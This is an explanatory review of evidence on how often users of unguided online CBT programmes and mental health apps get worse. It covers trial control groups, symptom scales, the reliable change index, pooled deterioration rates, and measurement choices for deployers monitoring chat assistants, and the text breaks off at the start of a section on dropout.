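# How often unguided digital mental health programmes make users worse, and how chat assistants should be monitored for harm

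## Unguided programmes and the ways their users can get worse

Digital mental health programmes are websites and apps that people use to work on depression, anxiety, insomnia and similar problems, often without meeting a therapist. The most studied type is iCBT, which is cognitive behavioural therapy taught through online lessons and exercises. Cognitive behavioural therapy is a talking treatment in which people learn to notice and test unhelpful thoughts and change the habits that keep a problem going. The online version costs little to run and reaches people who cannot get a therapist or do not want one. Under a law of December 2019, German health insurers pay for programmes that the federal medicines regulator has approved.

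Some users finish with worse symptoms than they started with. The programme may not have caused this, because depression and anxiety rise and fall on their own. This is a large part of why harm is hard to measure.

### What a user does

An unguided programme gives its users no professional support on the therapeutic content. *Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?* (Karyotaki, Kemmeren and colleagues, 2018) used this definition in an individual participant data meta-analysis, which works from each participant's own scores rather than the averages that trials publish. It pooled the records of 3,805 people with depressive symptoms from 13 trials. The programmes had five to eleven modules, and the trials measured depression again 6 to 16 weeks after people joined. Four trials offered technical help with the website, which does not count as guidance.

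*Treatment Without Cost?* (Baumeister, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2025) tested Novego Depression, a German example of an unguided programme. A new user answers a questionnaire, and the software picks twelve weekly modules from sixteen. For instance, a less active person gets "Discovering Activity", while a more active person gets "Self-Discovery" instead. Each module takes 45 to 60 minutes and combines explanatory texts, audio, video and exercises. Users list activities and plan rewards for doing them, practise social situations and mindfulness, and learn ways to prevent a relapse. They can ask for reminders by email or text message, but no therapist comments on what they write.

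Actual use is more uneven than planned. Of the 153 people with access to Novego in the trial, 35 never started. The average was about 15 logins over the twelve weeks, but individual totals ranged from 0 to 142.

A guided programme has the same sort of content as an unguided one and adds regular contact with a therapist or coach. *In the Absence of Effects* (Rozental, Andersson and Carlbring, 2019) describes the usual arrangement, in which the user works through one module a week and does homework, and a therapist sends feedback by email. *Evidence on Technology-Based Psychological Interventions in Diagnosed Depression* (Köhnen, Dreier and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 83 trials and sorted the guidance in them into five functions: answering questions, monitoring symptoms, encouraging people to continue, commenting on homework, and therapeutic work such as setting goals. Most guided programmes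 combined several of these, but a programme can be called guided without anyone monitoring the user's symptoms.

Authors also use the labels loosely. In *Consensus statement on the problem of terminology in psychological interventions* (Smoktunowicz, Barak and colleagues, 2020), 22 experts agreed that "guided", "unguided" and "assisted" mean different things to different people. One trial pooled by Karyotaki and colleagues gave therapist support to participants with moderate depression but not to those with mild depression, so the analysts removed 634 supported people to leave an unguided group. Participants in unguided trials also often meet a professional at some point. Everyone in the Novego trial, for example, first had a diagnostic interview at a medical centre. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* reserves the term "true" self-help for programmes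 open to anyone with no human contact, not even an interview, and reports that these have among the highest dropout rates and smallest effects in the field. Much of the trial evidence on unguided programmes therefore comes from people who had somewhat more contact with professionals than someone who finds a programme through a search engine.

Some apps contain a full course. LifeBuoy, for example, which is covered in *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions* (2023), is a six-week self-guided app for young adults who have had suicidal thoughts. Many other apps only record moods or symptoms and were not designed primarily as treatment, as *Internet-Delivered Psychotherapy for Anxiety Disorders and Depression* points out. Chat assistants are conversational AI products, either general-purpose or built for mental health, that people use to talk about their problems, and they usually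 have no course to complete.

### Trials, control groups and scales

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by chance to the programme or to a control group. This makes the groups alike on average at the start, so if they later differ by more than luck would explain, the programme is probably the cause. The control group matters even more for measuring harm than for measuring benefit, because it shows how many people would have got worse without the programme.

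Control groups differ between trials. People on a waiting list get the programme after the trial ends. People in usual care continue with any treatment they already have, such as medication or care from a doctor or therapist. Some trials use an attention placebo, which is neutral material that takes a similar amount of time. These conditions can overlap. In the Novego trial, the control group was on a waiting list, but both groups could use any other care they liked, and at the start 45% of participants were in outpatient psychotherapy and 41% took medication. The trial therefore compared Novego plus usual care with usual care alone. A waiting list could also make a programme seem safer than it is, because people who expect to get the programme in three months may put off looking for other help.

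Nearly all the measurements come from self-report questionnaires. Four recur throughout the literature, and a higher score on any of them means worse symptoms.

| Scale | What it covers | Items | Range | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire) | Depression, past two weeks | 9 | 0–27 | Mild from 5, moderate from 10, severe from 15 |
| BDI-II (Beck Depression Inventory) | Depression, past two weeks | 21 | 0–63 | Mild from 14, moderate from 20, severe from 29 |
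| CES-D (Center for Epidemiologic Studies Depression Scale) | Depressive symptoms, past week | 20 | 0–60 | Possible depression from 16 |
| GAD-7 (Generalized Anxiety Disorder scale) | Anxiety, past two weeks | 7 | 0–21 | Mild from 5, moderate from 10, severe from 15 |

Three points on the PHQ-9 are a larger change than three points on the BDI-II, so raw scores can't be compared directly between trials that use different scales. Two scales for the same condition can also give conflicting results for the same person. Baumeister and colleagues removed eight participants whose BDI-II and PHQ-9 scores had moved in opposite directions, because they judged the answers implausible. That is defensible in a trial of average benefit, but it would be a mistake in a system meant to find harm, since some of those people may really have got worse.

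### Bergin's observation

Long before the internet, psychotherapy researchers found that average results can hide patients who get worse. *Negative Effects From Psychological Treatments* (Barlow, 2010) recounts this history. In the 1950s, the psychologist Hans Eysenck argued that patients improved no more with psychotherapy than without it. Early studies seemed to support him, since treated and untreated groups had similar results on average. In 1966, Allen Bergin re-examined individual outcomes in seven such studies. Most untreated people had improved a little, while some treated people had become markedly better and others markedly worse, which cancelled out in the average. Bergin called this the deterioration effect, and by 1971 he had 30 studies in which treated patients got worse more often than comparable untreated people.

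The evidence was rough because groups often differed in severity from the start, many "untreated" people had found help elsewhere, and nobody had a proper statistical test for a difference in spread. Barlow also notes that no one could go back and find out who had deteriorated or why. Even so, any treatment could still harm some people when its average effect is beneficial or zero.

In the Novego trial, among participants who answered the final questionnaire, BDI-II scores fell by an average of 6.9 points in the programme group and 4.5 on the waiting list. The standard deviations of the change, which measure how widely individuals varied around those averages, were 8.4 and 8.3. Bergin's wider scatter among treated people therefore does not appear here, at least among those who stayed to the end. If the changes followed a bell curve, about a fifth of the programme group and nearly three in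 ten on the waiting list would have finished with a higher score than they began with, mostly by a few points. Baumeister and colleagues did not count these people. A rise of two points may also be only measurement noise, so researchers apply a threshold called the reliable change index before they speak of reliable deterioration.

### Kinds of bad outcome

Users can get worse in ways other than a higher symptom score. *Consensus statement on defining and measuring negative effects of internet interventions* (Rozental, Andersson and colleagues, 2014) was the first attempt to agree on what these are for online treatment. Ten experts used the Delphi technique, answering questions in rounds and revising their views after reading one another's replies. They concluded that researchers should expect negative effects, ask about them systematically in every trial and publish what they find. Köhnen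 and colleagues later drew on the statement for their own list of categories. They preferred the word "event" to "effect", because "effect" implies a cause that usually hasn't been established. The table distinguishes the two words for the same reason.

| Outcome | What counts | What it takes to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | The symptoms that the programme targets are worse at the second measurement | The same scale, completed twice |
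| New symptoms | Psychological symptoms outside the programme's target that the user did not have before | Questions that go beyond the target scale |
| Non-response | No real improvement | The same scale, completed twice |
| Negative effect | An unwanted experience that the user attributes, at least in part, to the programme | Asking the user |
| Adverse event | Any unwanted occurrence during use, whatever its cause; *serious* if it involves death, danger to life, hospital admission or lasting disability | Reports from users, relatives or clinicians, or medical records |
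| Dropout | The user stops using the programme, or stops answering questionnaires | Usage logs and missing answers |

One person can appear in several rows, and a method that finds one outcome may miss another. Boettcher and colleagues ran a trial of a programme for social anxiety in which 19 of 133 participants reported negative effects that they attributed to the treatment, according to a summary by the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy. The most common were new symptoms, which a social anxiety scale could easily have missed.

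Whether non-response belongs on the list is debatable. A useless treatment wastes time and money and may keep someone from a treatment that would have worked. But some conditions would not have improved in those weeks whatever anyone did. Non-response is common. Rozental and colleagues classified 567 of 2,118 people treated with iCBT, or 26.8%, as non-responders. The rate also depends heavily on when it is measured. In another study they cite, of social anxiety treatment, 69.9% of participants had not responded halfway through and 32.3% had not responded by the end. A monitoring system that flagged every user who had made no progress by week four would mostly flag people who were about to improve.

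Dropout is the hardest outcome to interpret, partly because it can mean two things. Some people stop using the programme. *Behind the Scenes of Online Therapeutic Feedback in Blended Therapy for Depression* cites an older review that put completion at 72% with a therapist, 65% with administrative support only and 26% with no support. Others leave the study, so they have no final score. In the trials that Karyotaki and colleagues pooled, 28.4% of people in the programme groups left the study, compared with 22% of controls. They may have left because they felt better, felt worse or were bored, and the trials mostly did not record the reason.

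### Proposed routes to harm

Researchers have suggested several ways that the lack of a human guide could make people worse. All are plausible, but none has been shown to cause deterioration in unguided programmes.

People may do the exercises wrongly. Cognitive behavioural therapy for anxiety often includes exposure, in which people face what they fear, and a temporary rise in anxiety is part of the method. A therapist can explain this and adjust the pace. A user alone may stop at the worst moment or continue when they should stop. In the Novego trial, 14 of 93 users agreed that they feared they had misapplied an exercise or misunderstood the content and had got worse as a result, but the trial did not check these fears against their scores. In Psykologtidningen's *vanligt med negativa behandlingseffekter* (2017), the Swedish psychologist Alexander Rozental suggests that a university education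 protects users because it helps them understand self-help material, and that a partner gives them someone to discuss the treatment with. But Karyotaki and colleagues found no association between deterioration and either education or relationship status, which counts somewhat against both suggestions for unguided programmes.

If users have read that a programme works and it does not help them, they may also blame themselves, as depressed people easily do. Eight of 90 Novego users agreed that the programme had made them feel to blame for their problems. Nobody has shown that this feeling worsens depression.

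A third worry is that an unguided programme offered as the first step delays effective care. Critics raised this about online health information as early as the 1990s. The Novego trial provides some evidence against it, since 38 of the 63 users who answered the question said the programme had made them more willing to see a therapist in person. But they may not have gone on to see one, and many of these people were already in treatment.

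Finally, a user may get worse without anyone noticing. Karyotaki and colleagues observe that most unguided programmes do not adapt to the user's current state and so do not respond when symptoms worsen. The programme need not cause the decline to do harm, because it can miss a chance to stop it. A trial against a waiting list will show no excess deterioration from such missed chances, however often they occur, because nobody is watching the people on the waiting list either. Only a comparison with people under someone's care could reveal this harm. Delayed care raises the same problem whenever the control group is also putting off treatment.

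### How a chat assistant differs from a fixed programme

Almost everything above concerns products whose content was written in advance. A clinician can read all sixteen Novego modules before the first user does, and if an exercise confuses people, the programme's makers can rewrite it for everybody. A chat assistant generates its replies during the conversation, so two people with the same problem may get different advice, and a harmful reply may exist in a single conversation that no reviewer ever opens. Generating replies this way could also help, because software that responds to what people type could react to a decline, which a fixed lesson cannot.

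Chat assistants also have no set dose. People may use one once, or for hours every night for a year, whereas a twelve-week course has an end and researchers can say how much of it a person received. *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions* lists dependence on treatment among the possible harms and notes that therapists usually set aside their last sessions to prepare patients for the ending. People who use a chat assistant may have no planned final session for this preparation.

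Most chat assistants are also open to anyone, whereas studies of digital treatments limited risk mainly by excluding high-risk groups, according to the same review. Of the 358 people who filled in the first Novego survey, the researchers turned away 26 because of bipolar disorder, psychosis, substance dependence or suicidal thoughts. A deployer (the company or institution that offers a chat assistant) should expect to have such people among its users, and a low rate of harm in screened volunteers is weak evidence about the risk to them.

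The last difference is that trials of fixed programmes ask participants to complete the same questionnaire at the start and at the end, and every deterioration rate depends on those two scores. Users of a chat assistant ordinarily complete neither questionnaire. Unless the deployer adds its own measurement, a user who stopped writing after recovering looks the same in the usage logs as one who stopped after getting worse.

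## How to decide that a user has got worse

A person's score can rise a little because they slept badly, or hesitated between two answers and chose differently this time. The reliable change index sets how large a rise must be before such noise is an unlikely explanation. The usual version comes from Jacobson and Truax's *Clinical Significance* (1991).

### The reliable change index

The index treats every score as a true score plus a random error. To measure the errors, researchers give a scale to the same people twice, too close together for much real change. The correlation between the two sets of scores is the scale's test-retest reliability, r. A scale with no random error has an r of 1, and 1 − r is the share of the variation in scores that comes from error.

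If a group's scores have a standard deviation of SD at the start, the typical error in a single score is SD × √(1 − r). A change score contains the errors of two measurements, which makes its typical error √2 times as large. When nothing has truly changed, 95% of change scores fall within 1.96 typical errors of zero. The smallest reliable change is therefore:

1.96 × SD × √(2(1 − r))

In the trials that Karyotaki and colleagues pooled, PHQ-9 scores had a standard deviation of 5.4 at the start, and they took the scale's reliability to be 0.84. This gives a typical error of 2.16 points for one score and 3.05 points for a change. The threshold for getting worse is 1.96 times 3.05, or 5.99 points, which means a rise of 6 because PHQ-9 scores are whole numbers. England's NHS talking therapies programme uses the same 6-point threshold, according to *The Effectiveness of Mindfulness-Based Cognitive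 Therapy (MBCT) in Real-World Healthcare Services*.

Here is how the index classifies three invented users:

| User | First PHQ-9 | Second PHQ-9 | Change | Change ÷ 3.05 | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 11 | 18 | +7 | 2.29 | Reliable deterioration |
| Ben | 8 | 13 | +5 | 1.64 | No reliable change |
| Carla | 23 | 27 | +4 | 1.31 | No reliable change |

Ben has gone from mild to moderate depression on the usual reading of the scale. Noise could plausibly explain a rise of 5, but that doesn't mean he stayed the same. His result is better described as "indeterminate", the term Blampied (2022) uses for such cases in *Reliable change and the reliable change index*. Carla has reached the maximum score of 27. Users who start at 22 or above can't rise by the 6 points the index requires, so it can never classify the most depressed users as deteriorated on the PHQ-9. A monitoring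 system needs another way to detect when they get worse.

### How the threshold moves the rate

Researchers usually take the standard deviation from their own participants, so the threshold depends on whom they recruited. In the trial reported in *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening*, the PHQ-9 standard deviation was 4. With the same reliability of 0.84, this gave a threshold of 4.4 points, and Ben would have counted as deteriorated. *A record-linkage study of post-stroke primary care psychological therapy effectiveness in England* (Suh, Bell and colleagues, 2025) reports a standard deviation of 5.6 among 1.9 million patients of the English talking therapies services. This raises the threshold to 6.2, so a score would have to rise by at least 7 points to count as deterioration. There is no reason to think the questionnaire itself was noisier in one group than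 in the other. *Improving the Reliability of the Reliable Change Index*, a preprint, criticises thresholds based on a single sample because they carry that sample's random error and differ between studies.

The threshold also depends on which measure of reliability is used for r. Rozental and colleagues used test-retest reliability. Some researchers instead use Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistent the answers to a scale's questions are at a single sitting. *Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Psychological Distress Associated With the COVID-19 Pandemic* used an alpha of 0.92 for the BDI-II and got a threshold of 6.09. Alpha doesn't account for day-to-day fluctuation, so it can overstate how precisely a scale measures change.

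These choices affect the two largest analyses of online programmes for depression. Ebert, Donkin and colleagues, in *Does Internet-based guided-self-help for depression cause harm?* (2016), applied fixed cut-offs of 7.63 points on the BDI and 7.68 on the CES-D to 18 trials of guided programmes, so a rise of 8 points on either scale counted as deterioration. Karyotaki and colleagues calculated a separate threshold for each of their trials. Their participants' starting scores varied much more, with a pooled standard deviation of 14.4 on the BDI-II against 8.2 on the BDI in the guided trials. Putting 14.4 into the formula with their reliability of 0.93 gives a threshold of 10.6. Single trials probably had smaller standard deviations than the pool, and so lower thresholds, but a rise of 9 points could still count as deterioration in one analysis and not in the other. Comparisons of the two headline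 rates, such as the one Karyotaki and colleagues make, therefore need some caution.

Ebert and colleagues also tried a rule that counted people as worse if their scores had risen by at least half. Under this rule, the rate hardly changed in the guided groups, from 3.36% to 3.12%, but fell from 7.60% to 5.20% in the control groups. A percentage rule requires a larger rise in points from people who start with higher scores, so a rise from 8 to 12 on the BDI counts but a rise from 24 to 35 does not.

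The loosest rule counts any rise of one point or more as worsening. When Karyotaki and colleagues applied it, the rate in the unguided groups rose from 5.8% under the strict rule to 26.2%. Most of the extra cases are hard to interpret, because more than four in ten people with no true change would score at least one point higher on the PHQ-9 through noise alone. The odds ratio compared with the control groups was 0.62 under the strict rule and 0.65 under the loose one, so the choice of threshold can multiply the rate by more than four and make almost no difference to whether users appear to do worse than non-users.

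### False alarms and missed cases

If nobody's true score changed, 5% of people would still show a reliable change, half of them for the worse, so about 2.5% would seem to have deteriorated.

Subtracting 2.5 percentage points from a published rate would overcorrect it, because most people in these trials improve, and in an improving group chance produces far fewer false alarms than 2.5%. Someone whose true score has fallen by 5 points would cross the threshold only with an upward error of 11 points, which fewer than one in a thousand such people will have.

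Missed cases are a bigger problem. The most detailed critique of the index, Andrew McAleavey's *When (Not) to Rely on the Reliable Change Index*, has a supplement (2023) that calculates how often the PHQ-9 would detect a true change of a given size. Even with a threshold of 5.2 points, slightly lower than the one above, the index would flag a true worsening of 3 points only 21% of the time, rising to 48% for 5 points and 86% for 8 points.

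People who get flagged also look worse than they are. When the true change is only as large as the typical error, observed changes that cross the threshold are on average 2.5 times the true change. The person's next score will usually be lower, and whoever is monitoring them may mistake the drop for recovery or credit it to their own response to the flag.

### Regression to the mean

People tend to look for help when they feel worst, and many trials admit only people above a minimum score. A high first score is therefore more likely to be too high than too low, and the second score tends to be lower for this reason alone, an effect called regression to the mean.

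Jacobson and Truax estimate a person's true score as r times the observed score plus (1 − r) times the population mean. If someone scores 20 on the PHQ-9, the population mean is 10 and r is 0.84, the estimate is 0.84 × 20 + 0.16 × 10 = 18.4. If nothing changes, this person's second score should be around 18.4. For a second score of 26 to be the expected result, their true score would have to rise by 7.6 points, not just the 6 points between the two observed scores.

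Natural recovery has a similar effect, which is often larger. In the trials that Karyotaki and colleagues pooled, the average PHQ-9 score in the control groups fell from 13.8 to 9.6. A user who starts and finishes at 14 has not deteriorated by any rule, but has done about 4 points worse than the average person without the programme. A product that kept people from recovering could do a lot of harm without pushing anyone over the deterioration threshold. To find this harm, researchers have to compare average scores, as well as deterioration rates, with those of a control group.

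### Checking every week

The index assumes one comparison between two scores. A product that gives users a PHQ-9 every week makes many comparisons, and each could produce a false alarm. If ten checks were independent and each had a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, about 22% of users with no true change (1 − 0.975¹⁰) would be flagged at least once.

But the checks aren't independent if each compares a new score with the same first score, because an error in the first score affects all ten. Under the same assumptions about noise, the true figure is about 14%. The false alarms are concentrated among people whose first score was too low by chance. A user whose first PHQ-9 was about 4 points too low has a roughly 90% chance of a false alarm within ten weeks, compared with about 3% for a user whose first score was exactly right. If a dashboard shows a user as deteriorated week after week, all of those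 flags may come from one bad first measurement.

Weekly scores also make it possible to measure how fast someone is getting worse. *The Duration-Adjusted Reliable Change Index* (Helmich, 2024) proposes a threshold that rises with the number of weeks a change takes. On the PHQ-9 it would be 6 points over one week, 9 over two and 12 over three. This rule detects abrupt shifts, including those that build up over several weeks without any single large step, but it works poorly for slow decline. Over ten weeks the threshold would be 33 points, which is more than the whole scale, even though the measurement error in the difference between two scores does not grow with the time between them. A monitoring system could use the rule to find sudden worsening, but it would still need the ordinary threshold to find people who get worse more slowly.

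### Criticisms and alternatives

Jacobson and Truax called a change "clinically significant" only if it passed the index and also moved the person into or out of the range of healthy people. Later researchers, including Karyotaki and colleagues, often use the index alone but still call the change clinically significant. McAleavey (2022), in *One in five, not one in 17, youth patients deteriorate during psychotherapy*, objects that a reliable change is only unlikely to be zero. It may be too small to matter, and many changes that do matter fall below the threshold.

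McAleavey also proposes estimating the share of a group that truly got worse. Observed changes vary both because true changes vary and because measurement adds error. The index already assumes a size for that error, so subtracting the error's variance from the observed variance gives an estimate of how the true changes are distributed. He applied this to a meta-analysis of psychotherapy for depressed young people in which 6% had reliably deteriorated. In units of the typical error, observed changes had a mean of −2.23 and a standard deviation of 2.70, which fell to 2.50 after the error was removed. In a bell curve with that mean and the smaller standard deviation, about 19% of changes are above zero, which means worsening. He concluded that one in five had truly got worse. For the control groups, his estimate was 36%, compared with 13% using the index.

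The 19% includes people who got worse by a fraction of a point, and it assumes that the changes follow a bell curve. McAleavey acknowledges that the assumptions are strong, though the 6% also relied on them. The method cannot identify which patients got worse, so it can't help a deployer decide whom to contact. But for estimating how common worsening is, it makes better use of the data than counting the people above a cutoff.

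For individuals, the supplement suggests reporting the probability that the person really changed in the direction their score did. When a PHQ-9 score rises, the probability that the person has got worse is 78% for a rise of 2 points, 87% for 3 and 97% for 5. Ben would then be reported as very probably worse, which is more useful to a clinician than "no reliable change". These figures assume that improvement and worsening were equally likely beforehand. Most people in treatment improve, so the figures are somewhat too high for a typical user whose score has risen.

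Other researchers would keep the index but change how people use it. The psychometrician Chris Evans (2025), in *Modelling the CTT RCI (Reliable Change Index)*, finds the usual practice increasingly "suspect". Blampied defends the index on the same grounds as Bergin's work on averages, and asks researchers to state exactly how they calculated it. He notes that some use 1.645 instead of 1.96 because they find 1.96 too strict. In the PHQ-9 example this would lower the threshold from 5.99 to 5.03, but a user would still need a rise of 6. Morgan-Lopez, Saavedra and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting the multilevel model for estimation of the reliable change index (RCI)*, extend the method to more than two time points, which suits weekly data better but takes more statistical skill.

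### Choices for someone setting up monitoring

The scale should cover the problem people use the product for and have a published test-retest reliability. Adding a second scale detects more kinds of worsening but also causes more false alarms. If a rise on either the PHQ-9 or the GAD-7 counts as worsening, the chance of a false alarm at each check can approach 5%.

A single first score is a weak baseline, for the reasons above. Averaging two scores taken a few days apart is better, and doing the same at the end is better still. If the errors are independent, averaging at both points reduces the smallest reliable change on the PHQ-9 from 6.0 to 4.2 points. The lowest score so far is a bad baseline because it is the most likely to be low by chance.

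The English talking therapies services are a good model for how often to measure symptoms. NHS England (2018) requires them to give the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 at every treatment session, so a patient who drops out still has a recent score. About a fifth of the patients studied by Suh and colleagues dropped out of therapy, but fewer than 1.5% of those with two or more sessions lacked a first or later score. By contrast, the COVID-19 trial had no final score for 6 of its 26 treated participants and counted them as unchanged, which would hide anyone who left because they were getting worse. The comparison group has to be measured at the same interval as the treated group.

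A fixed threshold from a large published sample is better than one recalculated for each new group of users, because recalculating can change the deterioration rate when only the mix of users has changed. For the PHQ-9, a rise of 6 points is a sensible default. Deployers would help even more by publishing the full distribution of change scores, so that others could apply a different threshold.

Finally, a second measurement a few days later can confirm a rise. Requiring both scores to be over the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate per check from 2.5% to about 0.5%, but it also misses more real cases. A true worsening of exactly 6 points exceeds the threshold half the time on one reading, but only a third of the time on two in a row. A deployer should therefore offer help after the first high score, but wait for the second before counting the user as worse in its statistics.

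## How often users of unguided programmes get worse

Karyotaki and colleagues found that about 6% of people who used an unguided iCBT programme for depression in trials reliably deteriorated within 6 to 16 weeks, compared with about 9% of similar people without the programme. Their analysis is still the best evidence on unguided programmes alone, because later pooled estimates either mix them with guided programmes or cover mental health apps in general.

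### The main estimate

Karyotaki and colleagues looked for every randomised trial that compared unguided iCBT with a control condition in adults with depressive symptoms. They found 16 and obtained the data from 13. Six of the 13 used a waiting list as the control, four used usual care, two used an attention placebo and one gave the control group nothing.

| Outcome | Programme groups | Control groups | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
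|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable deterioration | 5.8% | 9.1% | 0.62 (0.46–0.83) |
| Any rise of one point or more | 26.2% | 35.3% | 0.65 (0.55–0.76) |

The odds of deteriorating are the number of people who deteriorate divided by the number who do not. These odds are 0.062 in the programme groups (5.8 divided by 94.2) and 0.100 in the control groups (9.1 divided by 90.9). Dividing the first by the second gives the odds ratio of 0.62. A ratio below 1 means the odds of deteriorating were lower in the programme groups. The confidence interval is the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well.

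The odds ratios for reliable deterioration varied between trials no more than expected by chance, though with only 13 trials the test for variation could have missed a moderate amount of real variation. The published reports of the three missing trials did not give deterioration rates, so nobody can check whether including them would have changed the result.

The analysts also looked for moderators, characteristics that make a programme safer or riskier for some people than for others. They tested age, gender, education, relationship status, employment, anxiety disorders and the severity of depression at the start, and found none. But only 276 people in the dataset reliably deteriorated, too few to rule moderators out. For instance, the programme's odds ratio for university-educated people could have been anywhere from a third to almost three times the ratio for people with the least education.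 The trials also lacked usable data on earlier episodes of depression and on how long the current symptoms had lasted, which Karyotaki and colleagues name as possible risk factors. Deployers therefore can't conclude from the lack of a known moderator that a product is equally safe for everyone.

Karyotaki and colleagues found no association between completing more of the programme and deteriorating less often. If the programme itself protected people, this association should have appeared. But this estimate was also imprecise, and the odds of deterioration for someone who completed every module could have been anywhere from half to twice those for someone who completed none.

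### Raw rates and excess deterioration

The 5.8% is a raw rate, so it includes people who would have got worse anyway. Excess deterioration is the raw rate minus the rate in a comparable group without the programme. Here it is 5.8 − 9.1 = −3.3 percentage points, which means that about one fewer person in every 30 got worse with the programme than without it.

A company that knew only that 5.8% of its users had deteriorated could not tell whether its product was protecting people or harming them. If 3% of comparable people would have deteriorated without the product, the excess would be 2.8 percentage points, or 28 additional people in every thousand.

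Even a negative excess doesn't show that a programme harmed nobody. It is a net figure, in which the people a programme protects offset the people it harms. Take 1,000 users, of whom 91 would have deteriorated without the programme and 58 did deteriorate with it. Very different histories could lie behind these numbers:

| Scenario | Would have deteriorated anyway, and did | Deterioration prevented | Deterioration caused | Total who deteriorated |
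|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 58 | 33 | 0 | 58 |
| Some harm | 38 | 53 | 20 | 58 |
| Greatest possible harm | 0 | 91 | 58 | 58 |

A trial would give the same result in all three cases, because it never observes the same person both with and without the programme. The last row is far-fetched, but it sets an upper limit. If the 5.8% is right, the programme caused reliable deterioration in at most 5.8% of users by the end of the trial, and any share from zero up to that limit fits the data.

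A programme that helps users on average could still harm some of them. One woman interviewed for *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions* used an insomnia programme that asked her to track her sleep. At first, seeing how badly she had slept made her more anxious and kept her awake the next night. The programme helped her in the end, but someone else might have given up during those first bad weeks. A trial could detect such people if they shared a measurable trait, because the odds ratio in that subgroup might then rise above 1. Otherwise, researchers have to ask users about their experiences.

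### Other pooled estimates

Rozental's group ran a similar analysis of 2,866 patients in 29 trials of iCBT for many different problems. Of the treated patients, 122 (5.8%) reliably deteriorated, compared with 130 (17.4%) of the controls. The treated rate is the same as in the unguided trials, but it is 11.6 points below the control rate, compared with 3.3 points below in the unguided trials.

This may not mean that iCBT is more protective than the unguided trials suggest. The programmes were mostly guided, since this form of iCBT typically includes brief contact with a therapist, according to MDedge's coverage of the research. The dataset also contained almost three treated patients for every control, so some of the treated patients probably came from trials that had no untreated group. If so, the two percentages come partly from different trials.

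In the same analysis, treated patients were less likely to deteriorate if they were older, had a university degree or were in a relationship, but none of this held for the controls. Patients with more severe symptoms at the start deteriorated less often in both groups, as expected from regression to the mean. Karyotaki and colleagues could not confirm any of these predictors in unguided programmes, so these predictors are a poor basis for deciding who may use one.

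In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials*, Linardon, Fuller-Tyszkiewicz and colleagues (2024) found that 6.7% of mental health app users deteriorated across 13 groups, with a confidence interval from 4.3% to 10.1%. The odds ratio against control groups was 0.79 (0.62–1.01), so the apps may have prevented some deterioration or made no difference, but a large net harm is unlikely. Raw rates varied widely between trials while the odds ratios hardly varied, as one would expect if raw rates depend mainly on whom a trial recruits and how it measures them, since both affect the control group equally.

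But these figures cover only the trials that looked for harm and published what they found. Of the 171 app trials that Linardon and colleagues identified, 55 reported adverse events in any form, often with too little detail to judge the risk. Reporting was more common in trials of people with schizophrenia and of apps that monitor symptoms. *Methodological quality in randomised clinical trials of mental health apps* found that trials have become more likely to report adverse events over time. The pooled rates are too low if researchers are less inclined to publish a deterioration rate when it is high, but nobody knows how often this happens.

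The newest pooled estimate comes from Ciharova, Cuijpers and colleagues (2026), in *Modifiers of effectiveness and deterioration, and prognostic factors of adherence*. They combined the records of 1,094 women with depression during pregnancy or the year after birth, from five trials of guided programmes and four of unguided ones. The odds ratio for reliable deterioration was 0.80, with an interval from 0.49 to 1.32, so deterioration could be either less or more common among users than in the control group. If 10% of the control group deteriorated, for example, the rate among users could be as low as 5.2% or as high as 12.8%. There were too few trials to analyse the unguided programmes separately.

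Ciharova and colleagues also counted any rise in score as worsening. They write that users were less likely to worsen by this measure, but they report a risk ratio of 3.12, which would ordinarily mean that users were about three times as likely to worsen. Either the statement or the ratio is wrong, or the ratio was calculated the other way round, so the result is not fit to cite until they clarify it.

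| Analysis | What it pooled | Users who deteriorated | Controls who deteriorated | Odds ratio, users against controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karyotaki and colleagues | Unguided iCBT for depression, 13 trials | 5.8% | 9.1% | 0.62 (0.46–0.83) |
| Rozental's group | iCBT for many problems, 29 trials | 5.8% | 17.4% | 0.32 (0.23–0.45) |
| Linardon and colleagues | Mental health apps, 13 groups of users | 6.7% | Not stated | 0.79 (0.62–1.01) |
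| Ciharova and colleagues | Guided and unguided programmes for perinatal depression, 9 trials | Not stated | Not stated | 0.80 (0.49–1.32) |

Rozental's group reported a ratio of 3.10 for controls against treated patients, so the table shows the inverse to compare treated patients with controls. All four estimates favour the programmes, but the two most recent are closer to 1 and their intervals include 1.

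### Single trials

In most single trials of unguided programmes, fewer users deteriorated than in the comparison groups, but the numbers are very small. In *Guided and unguided internet-delivered psychodynamic therapy for social anxiety disorder*, 1 of 61 unguided users reliably deteriorated, compared with 6 of 60 people on the waiting list. In *Efficacy of an Internet-based self-help intervention with human guidance or automated messages*, a trial of a programme for loneliness, the figures were 5 of 97 with automated messages and 6 of 48 on the waiting list. If two or three people had answered differently, either comparison would have changed noticeably.

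A larger trial tested MindDoc, a German app that asks users about their symptoms every day, gives automated feedback and offers short courses. Kerber, Beintner and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of a Self-Guided Transdiagnostic Smartphone App on Patient Empowerment*, assigned 1,045 people with mild to moderate symptoms to the app plus usual care or to usual care alone. After eight weeks, 7.9% of the app group had deteriorated on the PHQ-9, 5.1 percentage points lower than the 13% in the control group.

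One trial, however, found more deterioration among app users than in the control group. *USleep* compared three kinds of audio in a sleep app with a control group of working adults. Sleep reliably deteriorated in 1.02% of the controls, but in 3.13% and 4.71% of the people who used two of the audio features. These percentages are based on few cases. Only 10 of the 408 participants who completed the final questionnaire had deteriorated, one of them in the control group. If the app had no effect, a control group of that size would have one case or none about a quarter of the time. The trial is not good evidence of harm, but it couldn't have ruled out a doubling of the deterioration rate either.

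### Could dropout explain the difference?

All of these rates depend on final scores, which many participants never gave. In the trials that Karyotaki and colleagues pooled, a larger share of people left the programme groups (630 of 2,220, or 28.4%) than the control groups (347 of 1,585, or 22%). If those who left were mostly getting worse, the programmes' apparent protection could be a result of the dropout.

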